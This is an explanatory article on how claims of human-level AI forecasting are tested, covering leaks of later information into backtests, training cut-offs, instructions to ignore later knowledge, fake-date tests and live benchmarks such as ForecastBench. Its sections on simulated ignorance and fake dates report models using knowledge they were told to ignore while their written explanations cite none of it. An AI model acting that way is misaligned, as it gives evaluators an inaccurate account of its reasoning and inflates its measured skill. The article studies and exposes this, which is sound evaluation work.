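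It is better to choose people first and then record everything they predicted. The AI Prophecy Index comes closer to this, tracking 22 predictions each by Leopold Aschenbrenner and the researcher Carl Shulman, and 12 by Cotra. None of the three runs a leading AI company, and someone still has to decide which of their sentences count as predictions.

Harsh grading can discourage leaders from making forecasts that anyone can check. Redwood worried that its own post might do this, and promised to praise company leaders who make clear short-term predictions and admit their misses. Amodei's next major forecast comes due soon. In January 2025 he said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Redwood expects Anthropic to be slow to admit it if powerful AI has not arrived by early 2027. An archive of the company's dated statements would show whether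 it revises the forecast before the deadline or only afterwards.

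## Claims of human-level AI forecasting that rested on past questions

An AI forecaster gives a probability for every question, so graders don't have to guess how confident it was, as they do with company leaders. But most early claims that AI forecasts as well as people came from backtests, which use questions about events that have already happened. The answers to those questions can reach the system in ways researchers overlook.

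In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a forecasting bot, FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, wrote that it beat experienced human forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them. The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each question it wrote search queries, summarised the articles it found, weighed reasons for and against, and gave a probability after a final check.

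The researchers tested the bot on 177 past Metaculus questions. They assumed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and let the bot see only articles published before a set date. Its accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points) and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%, so the bot's lead was half the margin of error. The announcement did not define accuracy. It could mean the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% or the average probability assigned to the actual outcomes, and neither is a proper scoring rule.

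### A correction for one side only

On the Brier score the bot at first trailed the crowd, with 0.0999 against 0.0952. It reached 0.0934 only after Platt scaling, a statistical correction for forecasters who stay too close to 50%. One version turns a probability p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number above 1. With a = 2, this is the formula that the Good Judgment Project's statisticians could use on their volunteers' average. With a = 1.73, a forecast of 70% becomes 81% and a forecast of 30% becomes 19%.

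The crowd's forecasts did not get the same correction, although averages of many people's forecasts are often too cautious as well. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been corrected too. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that a simple superhuman bot would make much of its work obsolete, but the objection is sound regardless. The sample was also too small to show whether the bot or the crowd was better. If their forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, MacKay's rule of thumb implies that luck could explain a gap of about 0.015 over 177 questions, and the bot's final lead was 0.0018.

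### The rerun

Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, ran the Center's code on 324 other questions opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141 (lower is better), according to the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*. The crowd's score was about 50% higher than before, so the new questions were harder, but the bot's score roughly doubled. The bot's score was about midway between the crowd's and that of someone who always says 50%.

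Halawi posted this result on social media, and one reader wanted someone else to check it before trusting it. The result fits his earlier study, in which an AI system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, but it does not show what went wrong in the first test. Halawi used the Center's search method, so later articles could have helped the bot on his questions too, and search leaks alone may not explain the drop.

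He also found that GPT-4o's training data included Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened at the end of October 2023. This was the subject of a Metaculus question, so that question couldn't test GPT-4o's ability to forecast.

Another critic tested the search engine on one of the bot's questions, whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. He searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", restricted to dates before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022, and the page's hidden code also had a 2022 date, but the text included updates from 19 April 2024. The critic later found that the bot's software did look for a "last updated" date, though he doubted that web pages report it reliably. His search showed how a leak could happen but did not prove that this article had reached the bot.

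One check did not require knowing any outcomes. A reader asked for the probability that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030 and got 35%, then asked about 2040 and got 30%. The second probability cannot be lower, because if Iran possesses a weapon before 2030, it has also possessed one before 2040.

Metaculus offered to cover the computing costs if the bot's makers entered it in a live tournament.

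### A better-documented claim

The next prominent claim came with much more evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, research each question separately and choose their own searches. A supervising copy finds where they disagree and searches again to settle those points. Platt scaling then adjusts the final probability.

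The main test used past questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, for which superforecasters had given their own probabilities. The system also forecast past questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability:

| Question set | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
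| ForecastBench, July 2024 | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| ForecastBench, August 2025 snapshot | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| July 2024 questions taken from prediction markets | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Heavily traded markets, April and May 2025 | 1,610 | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |

The system led the superforecasters on both of the larger ForecastBench sets, but chance would produce leads that large about 15% and 9% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The two sets are probably not independent, because the second is an updated snapshot of the same benchmark and its questions begin resolving on the same day. The 1,610 market questions cover only 322 markets, with a forecast for each on five dates.

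The Bridgewater team handled the correction more fairly than the Center for AI Safety had. Before Platt scaling, the system scored 0.1125 on the July 2024 questions, slightly behind the superforecasters, and here too the correction moved it slightly ahead. But the team also applied the correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that gave them their best score, and the system stayed ahead. For the system, the team used an exponent from an earlier paper to avoid tuning it to the test questions.

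Alur and colleagues call their system "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. That accurately describes these results, but how informative it is depends on how large a difference the test could have detected. FutureSearch criticises a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues that compared a group of language models with a human crowd on only 31 questions and treated Brier scores within 0.081 of each other as equivalent. The crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who answered 50% to every question, and therefore scored 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent to it.

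### How the future gets in

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected the ways a backtest can go wrong. They had no proof that any particular published result would fail once these flaws were fixed, but they argued that nobody could trust the results until then.

The most obvious leak occurs when a model's training data includes the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, scored 0.1195 on Bridgewater's heavily traded markets, better than o3's 0.1242. But its training data ran to March 2025, and some questions required forecasts as of 1 January 2025. The team chose o3 instead because Claude Sonnet 4 may have been trained on news from the weeks it was supposed to predict.

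Avoiding this requires a reliable training cut-off, but companies publish cut-offs to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes patchy, and don't guarantee that it has seen nothing later. The published date may also leave out data collected afterwards, such as users' ratings of answers. Halawi's question about the Speaker is one example. In another, GPT-4o said it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that it could have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. Bridgewater's report gives o3's cut-off as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates come before the July 2024 questions, but the discrepancy shows how loosely people use the term. A model's release date is a much firmer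 limit, since its makers cannot have trained it on anything later.

Search engines leak later information because web pages change while their dates stay the same. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, with results restricted to January to September 2024. One result dated 14 January mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Bridgewater's team asked a search service for the share price of the fashion company Tapestry as of July 2024 and got the price from July 2025, because the service had taken the figure from a live price display on the page.

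Search rankings can hint at the answer to a past question even if nobody has edited the pages since. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 returns a surprising amount about American politics, because the search engine ranks old pages using data from after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Similarly, an article that correctly predicted an event may rank higher today than one that got it wrong.

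The questions themselves can also give the answer away, especially when researchers write them afterwards from news reports. One such dataset includes a question about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so the question's existence suggests that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on part of this dataset, gave it no news, and tested it on later questions from the same source. It got up to 80% right, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. The model had no information about the events, so it must have learned patterns in how the writers made the questions.

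Real questions from the past can leak their answers in a similar way if researchers keep only those that have resolved. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is No, because nobody could have confirmed a Yes yet. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one older dataset and 10% in another.

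### What date filters let through

Examples like these show that leaks happen, but not how often. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often they occur on Google and DuckDuckGo. They had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They ran the searches with the date filter set to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question from each engine.

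Another language model, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, then graded every page from 0 (nothing useful from after the opening date) to 4 (the page reveals the answer). Two people graded 134 of the pages as a check. They gave the same grade as the model 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. About a third of all pages contained information from after the cut-off. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions:

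| Share of questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information about the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| A major clue or more | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some of the leaks would get past a careful filter. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, Google returned a page that was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran by 2024, it returned a CNN timeline of the conflict running to 2025. A reader can infer the answer because the timeline lists no war, even though no sentence states it.

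Searches on older questions leak more because pages have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cut-off was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. FiveThirtyNine's questions were less than a year old, so the rate for its searches may have been closer to 27%.

To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025:

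| What the model could read | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.244 |
| Only pages without leaks | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major clues or the answer | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 0.129 |

Pages without leaked information barely improved the model's forecasts, but pages that leaked information about the outcome cut its error score by more than half. The model did slightly worse with only the pages that gave the answer than with a mix of leaked pages. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the additional clues in the mix kept it from misreading a single page.

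The drop from 0.24 to 0.11 probably overstates the effect of leaks in a typical backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page with the answer, and the model was given only the leaked pages, although clean pages outnumbered them by about fifteen to one. Alur and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b was better at exploiting leaks than any other model they tried. In their own backtest on heavily traded markets, it scored 0.1076, better than every other model and the market price. They then found that 17% of its searches had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and called the result "a mirage".

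### How much leakage it takes

A small share of leaked questions can change a comparison. Suppose a system's true Brier score is 0.18, but one question in ten leaks its answer and the system scores 0.01 on those. The backtest will show

0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.163.

If the human crowd scores 0.17 on the same questions, the system looks better than the crowd by 0.007 when it is really worse by 0.01. A score of 0.01 is realistic for a typical leaked question, since the median score in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment was 0.014 when the model read only pages with the answer. The average was higher because the model was still badly wrong on a few questions.

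The same arithmetic applies to the AIA Forecaster's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters on the July 2024 questions. If the two were equally accurate without leaks, and the system scored 0.01 on any question that leaked, leaks on 17 of the 498 questions (3.4%) would produce the whole lead.

Alur and colleagues had a language model check the search results for leaks, and they reviewed 502 results by hand. Of the 81 results the model had flagged, 16 were real leaks. It had missed nine leaks among the other 421. From this the team estimated that 1.65% of all search results leaked.

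This estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full set, so the sample overstates how well the model caught leaks. At the sample's rate of nine leaks per 421 unflagged results, about 89 of the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set would have leaked. Adding the roughly 47 real leaks among the flagged results gives a leak rate of 3.1%. That figure is also rough because it relies on only nine missed leaks.

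Both percentages are shares of search results, and the system may use many results for one question. If each forecast drew on 20 results and leaks were independent, a 1.65% rate would affect 28% of questions and a 3.1% rate would affect 47%. The true figures are probably lower, because leaks cluster on topics such as share prices and chess ratings, and many of them reveal little.

The team ran two checks on an earlier stage of the system, before the supervisor and the correction. Removing every flagged response changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166. Neither change is large enough to erase the lead, but both checks depend on the flags, and if the 3.1% figure is right, the flagging model missed about two-thirds of the leaks.

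The team's live trial is the best evidence that the system's forecasting skill was real. On seven nights in August 2025 they collected forecasts on open prediction markets, and 64 of those markets had closed by 26 August. The system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111, where lower is better. Without search the system scored 0.3609, much worse than forecasting 50% every time, so nearly all its skill on these questions came from recent news.

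No answers could leak in this trial, but 64 markets are too few to show whether the AI or the market forecast better, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. The trial also compared the AI with the market, so it did not test the claim about superforecasters. Later live results made parity more plausible. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached it, though Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions what the benchmark's market scores measure.

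### When a clean backtest still misleads

A system can do well in a leak-free backtest and then do worse in use. One possible reason is that it copied human forecasts in the backtest. Many benchmark questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where a search can turn up the crowd's current probability. On the 76 ForecastBench questions from markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 with the market price and 0.085 without it (lower is better). A user who asks about something nobody is betting on gets a forecast without that help.

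Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times backtest of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI matched the market, and in its written reasoning for one meeting it reported relying heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits commercially if the AI appears to depend on the market, but the system's own explanation supports that conclusion. Matching the market this way can give a quick summary of market opinion, but it adds nothing for someone who can already see the price.

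Luck can also affect a whole period at once. Many questions about American policy in 2025, for example, depended on who won the 2024 election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hidden coin flip. After heads, every question in the test has a two-thirds chance of Yes, and after tails, every question has a one-third chance. An honest forecaster, who cannot see the coin, says 50% each time and expects a log score of −0.69 per question. A gambler who always says 67% expects −0.64 after heads and −0.87 after tails. The gambler is worse on average, at −0.75, but beats the honest forecaster about half the time on a long enough test. If researchers compare many systems on one past period, the top one may have ranked first because it assumed the right winner, and the next period will depend on a different event.

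The mix of questions can also differ from what users need. In one count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half came from a database of armed conflict and followed two templates, which ask whether a type of violent event will become more frequent in a given country. Skill at extrapolating such trends may not help a forecaster predict whether a government will pass a law. The AIA Forecaster's results varied with the questions. It was ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench but behind the market price on heavily traded political and economic questions.

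Foreseeing rare events also improves an average Brier score only a little. Suppose 50 questions have an even chance of Yes and 50 have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the even questions averages 0.125. A second forecaster, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even questions, averages about 0.10, which is better. Somebody who wants warnings of disasters should prefer the first forecaster, but a ranking by average score would put the second ahead.

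Backtests also tend to favour questions that resolve quickly, because the events must fall between the end of the model's training data and the day of the test. That period is shrinking as companies release models sooner after training them. Paleka and colleagues warn that it could disappear altogether if companies start updating their models' knowledge continuously.

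## Attempts to make tests on past questions trustworthy

Developers still want backtests because live tests are too slow to guide their work. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, describes this problem in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). A live tournament takes a few months to show whether a change to FutureSearch's system helped, and by then the news and the rival systems have changed too. Testing on the company's collection of 1,907 past questions gives an answer within hours, for about $2,000.

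A backtest can also give two versions of a system the same questions and evidence, so neither gets easier questions. Using 1,810 shared questions, FutureSearch measured a gap of 0.010 between two systems, with a margin of error of about ±0.003. With 200 questions, the margin would be about ±0.009, nearly as large as the gap.

A developer who keeps adjusting a system to the same past questions may end up with one that does well only on those questions, so FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the final test.

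### Saving the web in advance

El Lahib and colleagues showed that date filters on ordinary search engines let through too much later information for backtests. FutureSearch instead saves the pages before anyone knows the outcome. *Backtesting with LLMs* explains that when FutureSearch writes a question, its software collects everything it can find on the subject, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages. The AI forecaster can read only those pages in the backtest.

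Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025), in *Bench to the Future*, introduced a benchmark built this way and found results comparable to live forecasts on open questions. The second edition, which Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, describe, has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,100 saved pages each. Because the evidence never changes, the researchers could separate skill at searching from skill at judging. They ran each model twice, once doing its own research in the saved pages and once with a ready-made research summary and no search:

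| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, ready-made summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus did best when it could search, and Gemini did best when all four had the same evidence.

Saved pages don't stop a model from recalling what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025 on these questions. The first edition's 299 questions are already too old to test most leading models. FutureSearch therefore has to keep writing new questions, and scores from different editions cannot be compared.

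The order of search results can also hint at the outcome. FutureSearch runs a live search for each query and returns only the pages it has saved, so the order still comes from a present-day search engine. *FutureSim*, a benchmark of 330 questions from early 2026, avoids this problem by giving the system a stored collection of news articles and no internet connection, as *OracleProto* (2026) notes in a comparison of benchmark designs.

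A stored collection can also leave out something important. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and on 89 all eight forecasts fell on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers cannot tell whether the saved pages lacked the crucial information, the question was too hard, or an unlikely event happened. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the system access to the live web and tries to filter out answers. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) combines an archive with web access limited by date. Both approaches give the forecaster more to read, but they have to catch leaks that a closed archive prevents. Bridgewater's leak detector may have missed about two-thirds of leaks.

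### Replaying prediction markets

Prediction markets supply questions, outcomes and a human forecast for comparison, since the price on a past day shows what traders believed then. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays 216 yes/no questions from the market Polymarket. The AI forecaster searches 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums, written between January 2024 and January 2026. Each has an exact creation time, and the database returns only those written before the question's cut-off, which is the day before the market closed, or 31 January 2026 for markets that closed after that date.

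Ye and colleagues tested nine freely downloadable models, all older than the events they were asked about, with and without the Reddit archive. The archive improved the Brier scores of eight, including the largest of the three Qwen3 models, which went from 0.234 to 0.179. It did the most harm on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs never reach number one, so models without the archive usually answered No, correctly. With it, they treated fans' excitement as evidence for Yes.

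The choice of questions probably makes the archive look more useful for forecasting than it is. Ye and colleagues had a language model rate the Reddit evidence on each market after the outcome was known, and "strong" evidence meant explicit support for the side that won. They kept only the markets rated "strong" overall, but a live forecaster cannot select questions this way because they don't know which ones Reddit will be right about.

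They also chose almost equal numbers of Yes and No outcomes, although 83% of the resolved markets had ended in No. A forecaster who knew this and gave every question a 17% chance of Yes would score 0.14 on the full pool and 0.35 on the balanced set. Balancing the outcomes stops a model from doing well by always saying No, but it also penalises a model that sensibly starts from the 17% base rate.

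Reddit posts can also hint at what happened after the cut-off. The archive leaves out posts with fewer than five votes, and some votes may arrive later. It also leaves out deleted posts, and people may be more likely to delete predictions that turned out wrong.

*Hindcast* does not stop newer models from answering from memory once they have trained on news about these markets. Ye and colleagues plan to add markets as they resolve, but unless they also extend the archive beyond January 2026, its evidence on the new markets will be months old.

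Paleka and colleagues propose openly giving AI systems the past market price and scoring only how much they improve on it, so finding and copying the price gives them no advantage.

### Telling a model to forget

A cheaper approach is to instruct the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. If that worked, researchers could test models on decades of old questions.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' training cut-offs, and the rest resolved after all the cut-offs. The models scored about 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones (lower is better). Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, so the new questions were not much harder.

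The researchers then told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. This closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between old and new questions. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because the models' training data contains far more text about elections and wars than about company figures.

Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events in their explanations, 98.8% of which passed an audit. Yet their scores on old questions improved more suspiciously than those of the other models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, while citing a historical rate of 10% to 20%. It may have had good reasons to go below that rate, or it may have remembered that there was no ceasefire.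 Its explanation doesn't show which.

### What a false date reveals

Economists call the use of later information lookahead bias, and finance researchers were testing language models for it before most forecasting benchmarks existed. Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa looked for forecasts that were too accurate to have been made without later information, such as correct calls on very close elections. Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin studied stock predictions based on anonymised text, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a company and recall what happened to it.

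*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether a model uses knowledge it was told to ignore. The two Bank of Russia economists gave a model three US figures from May 2005: an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. They told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and asked it to forecast the interest rate a year later. They then repeated the request with the same figures but gave the date as February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction would have no knowledge of either period, so its two forecasts should be about the same. If they differ, the date has probably led the model to use something it knows about 2005.

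They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for its false counterpart. All three models failed on interest rates, inflation and growth. The forecasts differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

In the November 2008 test, all three models made lower forecasts with the real date than with the false one. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a sensible explanation for its pessimistic forecast, based on the figures, and mentioned no later event. With the same figures and a 2030 date, its response expressed more concern about inflation.

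A model can fail the test without having information about the outcome. The instruction also ruled out knowledge of the three years before the forecast, which a real forecaster in 2008 would have had. In the May 2021 test, the models forecast faster growth when given the real date because they took account of the recovery from the pandemic, as anybody at the time would have. Eliseev and Seleznev found only a few explanations that mentioned events after the forecast date. In one, dated August 2008, a model based its inflation forecast on the collapse in oil prices later that year.

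A model's forecasts might also change when the date is 2030 for reasons other than memory. The economists checked this with later dates and found that the date had some effect, including a seasonal pattern in one model's growth forecasts, but the effect was usually much smaller than the gap between real and false dates. A model could also pass the test while using knowledge it should not have, if it used that knowledge for both dates. The test also cannot measure how much such knowledge has raised a backtest score.

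### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to keep knowledge of 2020 out of a model is to train it only on text written before then. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, has proposed training a model on text up to 2019 and asking it to forecast events such as Covid-19. *DatedGPT* is a series of models, each with a training cut-off in a different year, and Talkie is a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on text up to 1930.

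These models can show whether a forecasting method works on events they have never read about. But training a large model for every date is expensive, and Eliseev and Seleznev report that the year-by-year models they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. A small model's score is weak evidence of how well a leading commercial system forecasts. A bigger budget would only partly fix this, because a model with a 2019 cut-off would still lack everything that today's systems have learned since. The training text also needs reliable dates, which web pages do not always have.

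### Correcting the score

Many developers check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off. If it does much better on the earlier ones, they suspect that it memorised the answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cut-offs, and split those questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, although none could have memorised the answers. A model has better background knowledge of the months just after its training ends than of the following year.

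The same objection applies to Li and colleagues' 52%, some of which may be due to background knowledge. But they had also told the models not to use background knowledge, so the instruction still failed.

Zhang and Stadie call the gain from leakage the inflation, B. It is the average amount by which a backtest makes a model's Brier score look better than it would have been without the leak, on questions from before the cut-off. The correction is

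adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + B.

To show where B comes from, they assume that a leak pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest one, and squaring it leaves (1 − w)² of the honest Brier score. The leak therefore improves the score on that question by

honest Brier score × w(2 − w).

If an honest forecast gives a 30% chance to an event that then happens, its Brier score is 0.49, where lower is better. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, lowers the score to 0.12, a quarter of the original penalty. If the honest forecast had been 95%, even perfect memory of the outcome could have improved the score by only 0.0025. The number of leaked questions is therefore a poor guide to how much leakage inflates the results, because most of the inflation comes from questions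 with surprising outcomes.

Nobody can calculate B from the model's own scores, however many questions there are, because the honest score is unknown. An outside reference is necessary, such as a similar model that has not seen the outcomes. With made-up Brier scores, the comparison looks like this:

| | Questions before the tested model's cut-off | Questions after it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.12 | 0.20 |
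| Comparison model, no leak | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The tested model's score worsens by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.03. If background knowledge fades equally fast in both, the remaining 0.05 of the tested model's decline is inflation, and its adjusted score before the cut-off is 0.17.

Testers can also look for leaks by comparing a model's errors on questions resolved just before and just after its cut-off date. Background knowledge should fade gradually, but memory of outcomes stops at the cut-off, so a sudden jump in errors there suggests a leak. This comparison measures the leak only near that date.

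Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by planting leaks. They further trained two copies of one model on 95 million tokens (fragments of words) each, including 0 to 64 articles about each of 988 forecasting questions. One copy's articles gave the outcomes, and the other copy's matching articles left them out. The leaky copy gained nothing on questions with no articles, about 0.01 on those with one and 0.063 on those with 64. The formula's predictions were within the margin of error for seven of ten groups of questions and too high for the hardest ones.

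The jump at the cut-off was 0.052 in the leaky copy and 0.012 in the clean one, so the method detected the leak. But the true average inflation was 0.024, so adding the jump to a backtest score would have overcorrected it. The jump was too large because most of the planted outcomes were No, and the leaky copy had learned to lean towards No on all questions, which hurt its forecasts after the cut-off.

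Results on commercial models were mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared four of them with models that had later cut-offs and found no significant jump at any of the four models' cut-off dates. But the smallest leak they could reliably detect was between 0.05 and 0.11, more than ten times the AIA Forecaster's lead of 0.0034 over superforecasters. A second comparison, with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes occurred, showed a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cut-off.

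The result also depends on the comparison model. One model showed an apparent inflation of 0.055 when the researchers compared it with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not when they compared it with GPT-5. The correction can therefore reveal a large leak, but it cannot yet show whether an AI or a human crowd predicts better when their results are close.

### What a published backtest should disclose

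FutureSearch's third benchmark is an example of good disclosure, though it leaves some doubt about the result. Its questions date from late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5's training data run to May, so the model could have seen some outcomes in training. Before publishing the model's score, FutureSearch asked it five questions about events in May, such as who won Eurovision, and it got none right. The company also looked for suspiciously certain forecasts, checked the dates of the sources behind the model's biggest wins, and tested whether its lead was larger on questions close to its cut-off. It found no sign of leaked outcomes, but warned that fresher knowledge of the spring's news could still have helped the model search.

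These checks make a large leak unlikely. They are weaker against faint memories, since a model that cannot name a winner may still favor the right one. By Zhang and Stadie's formula, a 30% pull toward the right answer gives half the benefit of knowing it. Clean sources are limited evidence for the same reason that Li and colleagues' clean explanations were.

FutureSearch also writes the questions and runs the tests. Its own system, whose design it keeps secret, ranks first with a score of 0.116, ahead of Opus 5 at 0.120. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* takes its scores from FutureSearch's page, so matching figures there don't independently confirm the results.

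Other developers disclose less. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the software around the model. This software can change the result. GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 when FutureSearch ran it in OpenAI's software instead of FutureSearch's own, but the run cost about four times as much.

To check a backtest, an outsider needs:

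- every question, with its resolution criteria, outcome and the date somebody wrote it, plus the rule for choosing questions and a list of those dropped;
- the exact model, its release date, its training cut-off and the source of that date;
- the instructions, software and spending limits, any correction to the probabilities, and the number of versions that the developers tried on the same questions;
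- the saved pages, when the developers saved them, how the search ranked them, and which ones the system read;
- each individual forecast, including failed runs, and the baseline's forecasts on the same questions;
- the checks for leaks, and the smallest leak that they could have detected.

FutureSearch comes close to this with its second benchmark, for which it released the questions, criteria, research pages, outcomes and its best system's forecasts. Missing forecasts can affect scores. Grok 4.20 completed only 1,300 of the 1,417 questions, so its average could look better or worse depending on which ones it skipped. The benchmark version also matters, because the third benchmark grew from 1,907 questions to 2,386 during 2026, while its numerical questions fell from 392 to 371. A sceptic who has the individual forecasts can remove any question that looks leaked and recalculate every score.

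## Live tests of AI forecasters: ForecastBench and FutureEval

Live tests rule out leaked answers, but they make it harder to compare forecasters. Developers release new AI systems all year, each system answers whichever questions are open at the time, and skilled human forecasters cost too much to bring back for every round.

The two best-known public tests compare AI systems with human forecasters in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench collected superforecasters' answers once, in July 2024, and uses statistics to compare every later AI system with the superforecasters. Metaculus's FutureEval has a team of professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots each season.

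### Two kinds of question

ForecastBench releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). Software writes 250 "dataset questions" by filling templates with figures from public sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and a database of armed conflict. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the preceding year. The other 250 are "market questions" taken from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

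Forecasters see the latest figure for each dataset question. On the main leaderboard, called the tournament board, they also see each market question's price from about ten days before forecasts were due. Systems on this board can use search, several models and any other help. A separate baseline board ranks models that work alone and see no price.

The software checks for new outcomes every night and recalculates the rankings. A new system joins the tournament board after 50 days, because its score is unstable until enough questions have resolved. Until then it appears on a preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions and takes about ten days to produce a ranking.

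### Comparing people who answered different questions

A raw Brier score is unfair when one forecaster faced harder questions than another. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, and for market questions the estimate is the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts were due. Here are two made-up questions, both of which resolve Yes:

| | Market price | Forecast | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score |
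|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 95% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |
| Hard question | 30% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.49 | −0.19 |

The forecaster's raw score is much worse on the hard question, but the adjusted score is better because the forecaster was closer to the truth than the market. Someone who submits the due-date price on every question gets an adjusted score of zero.

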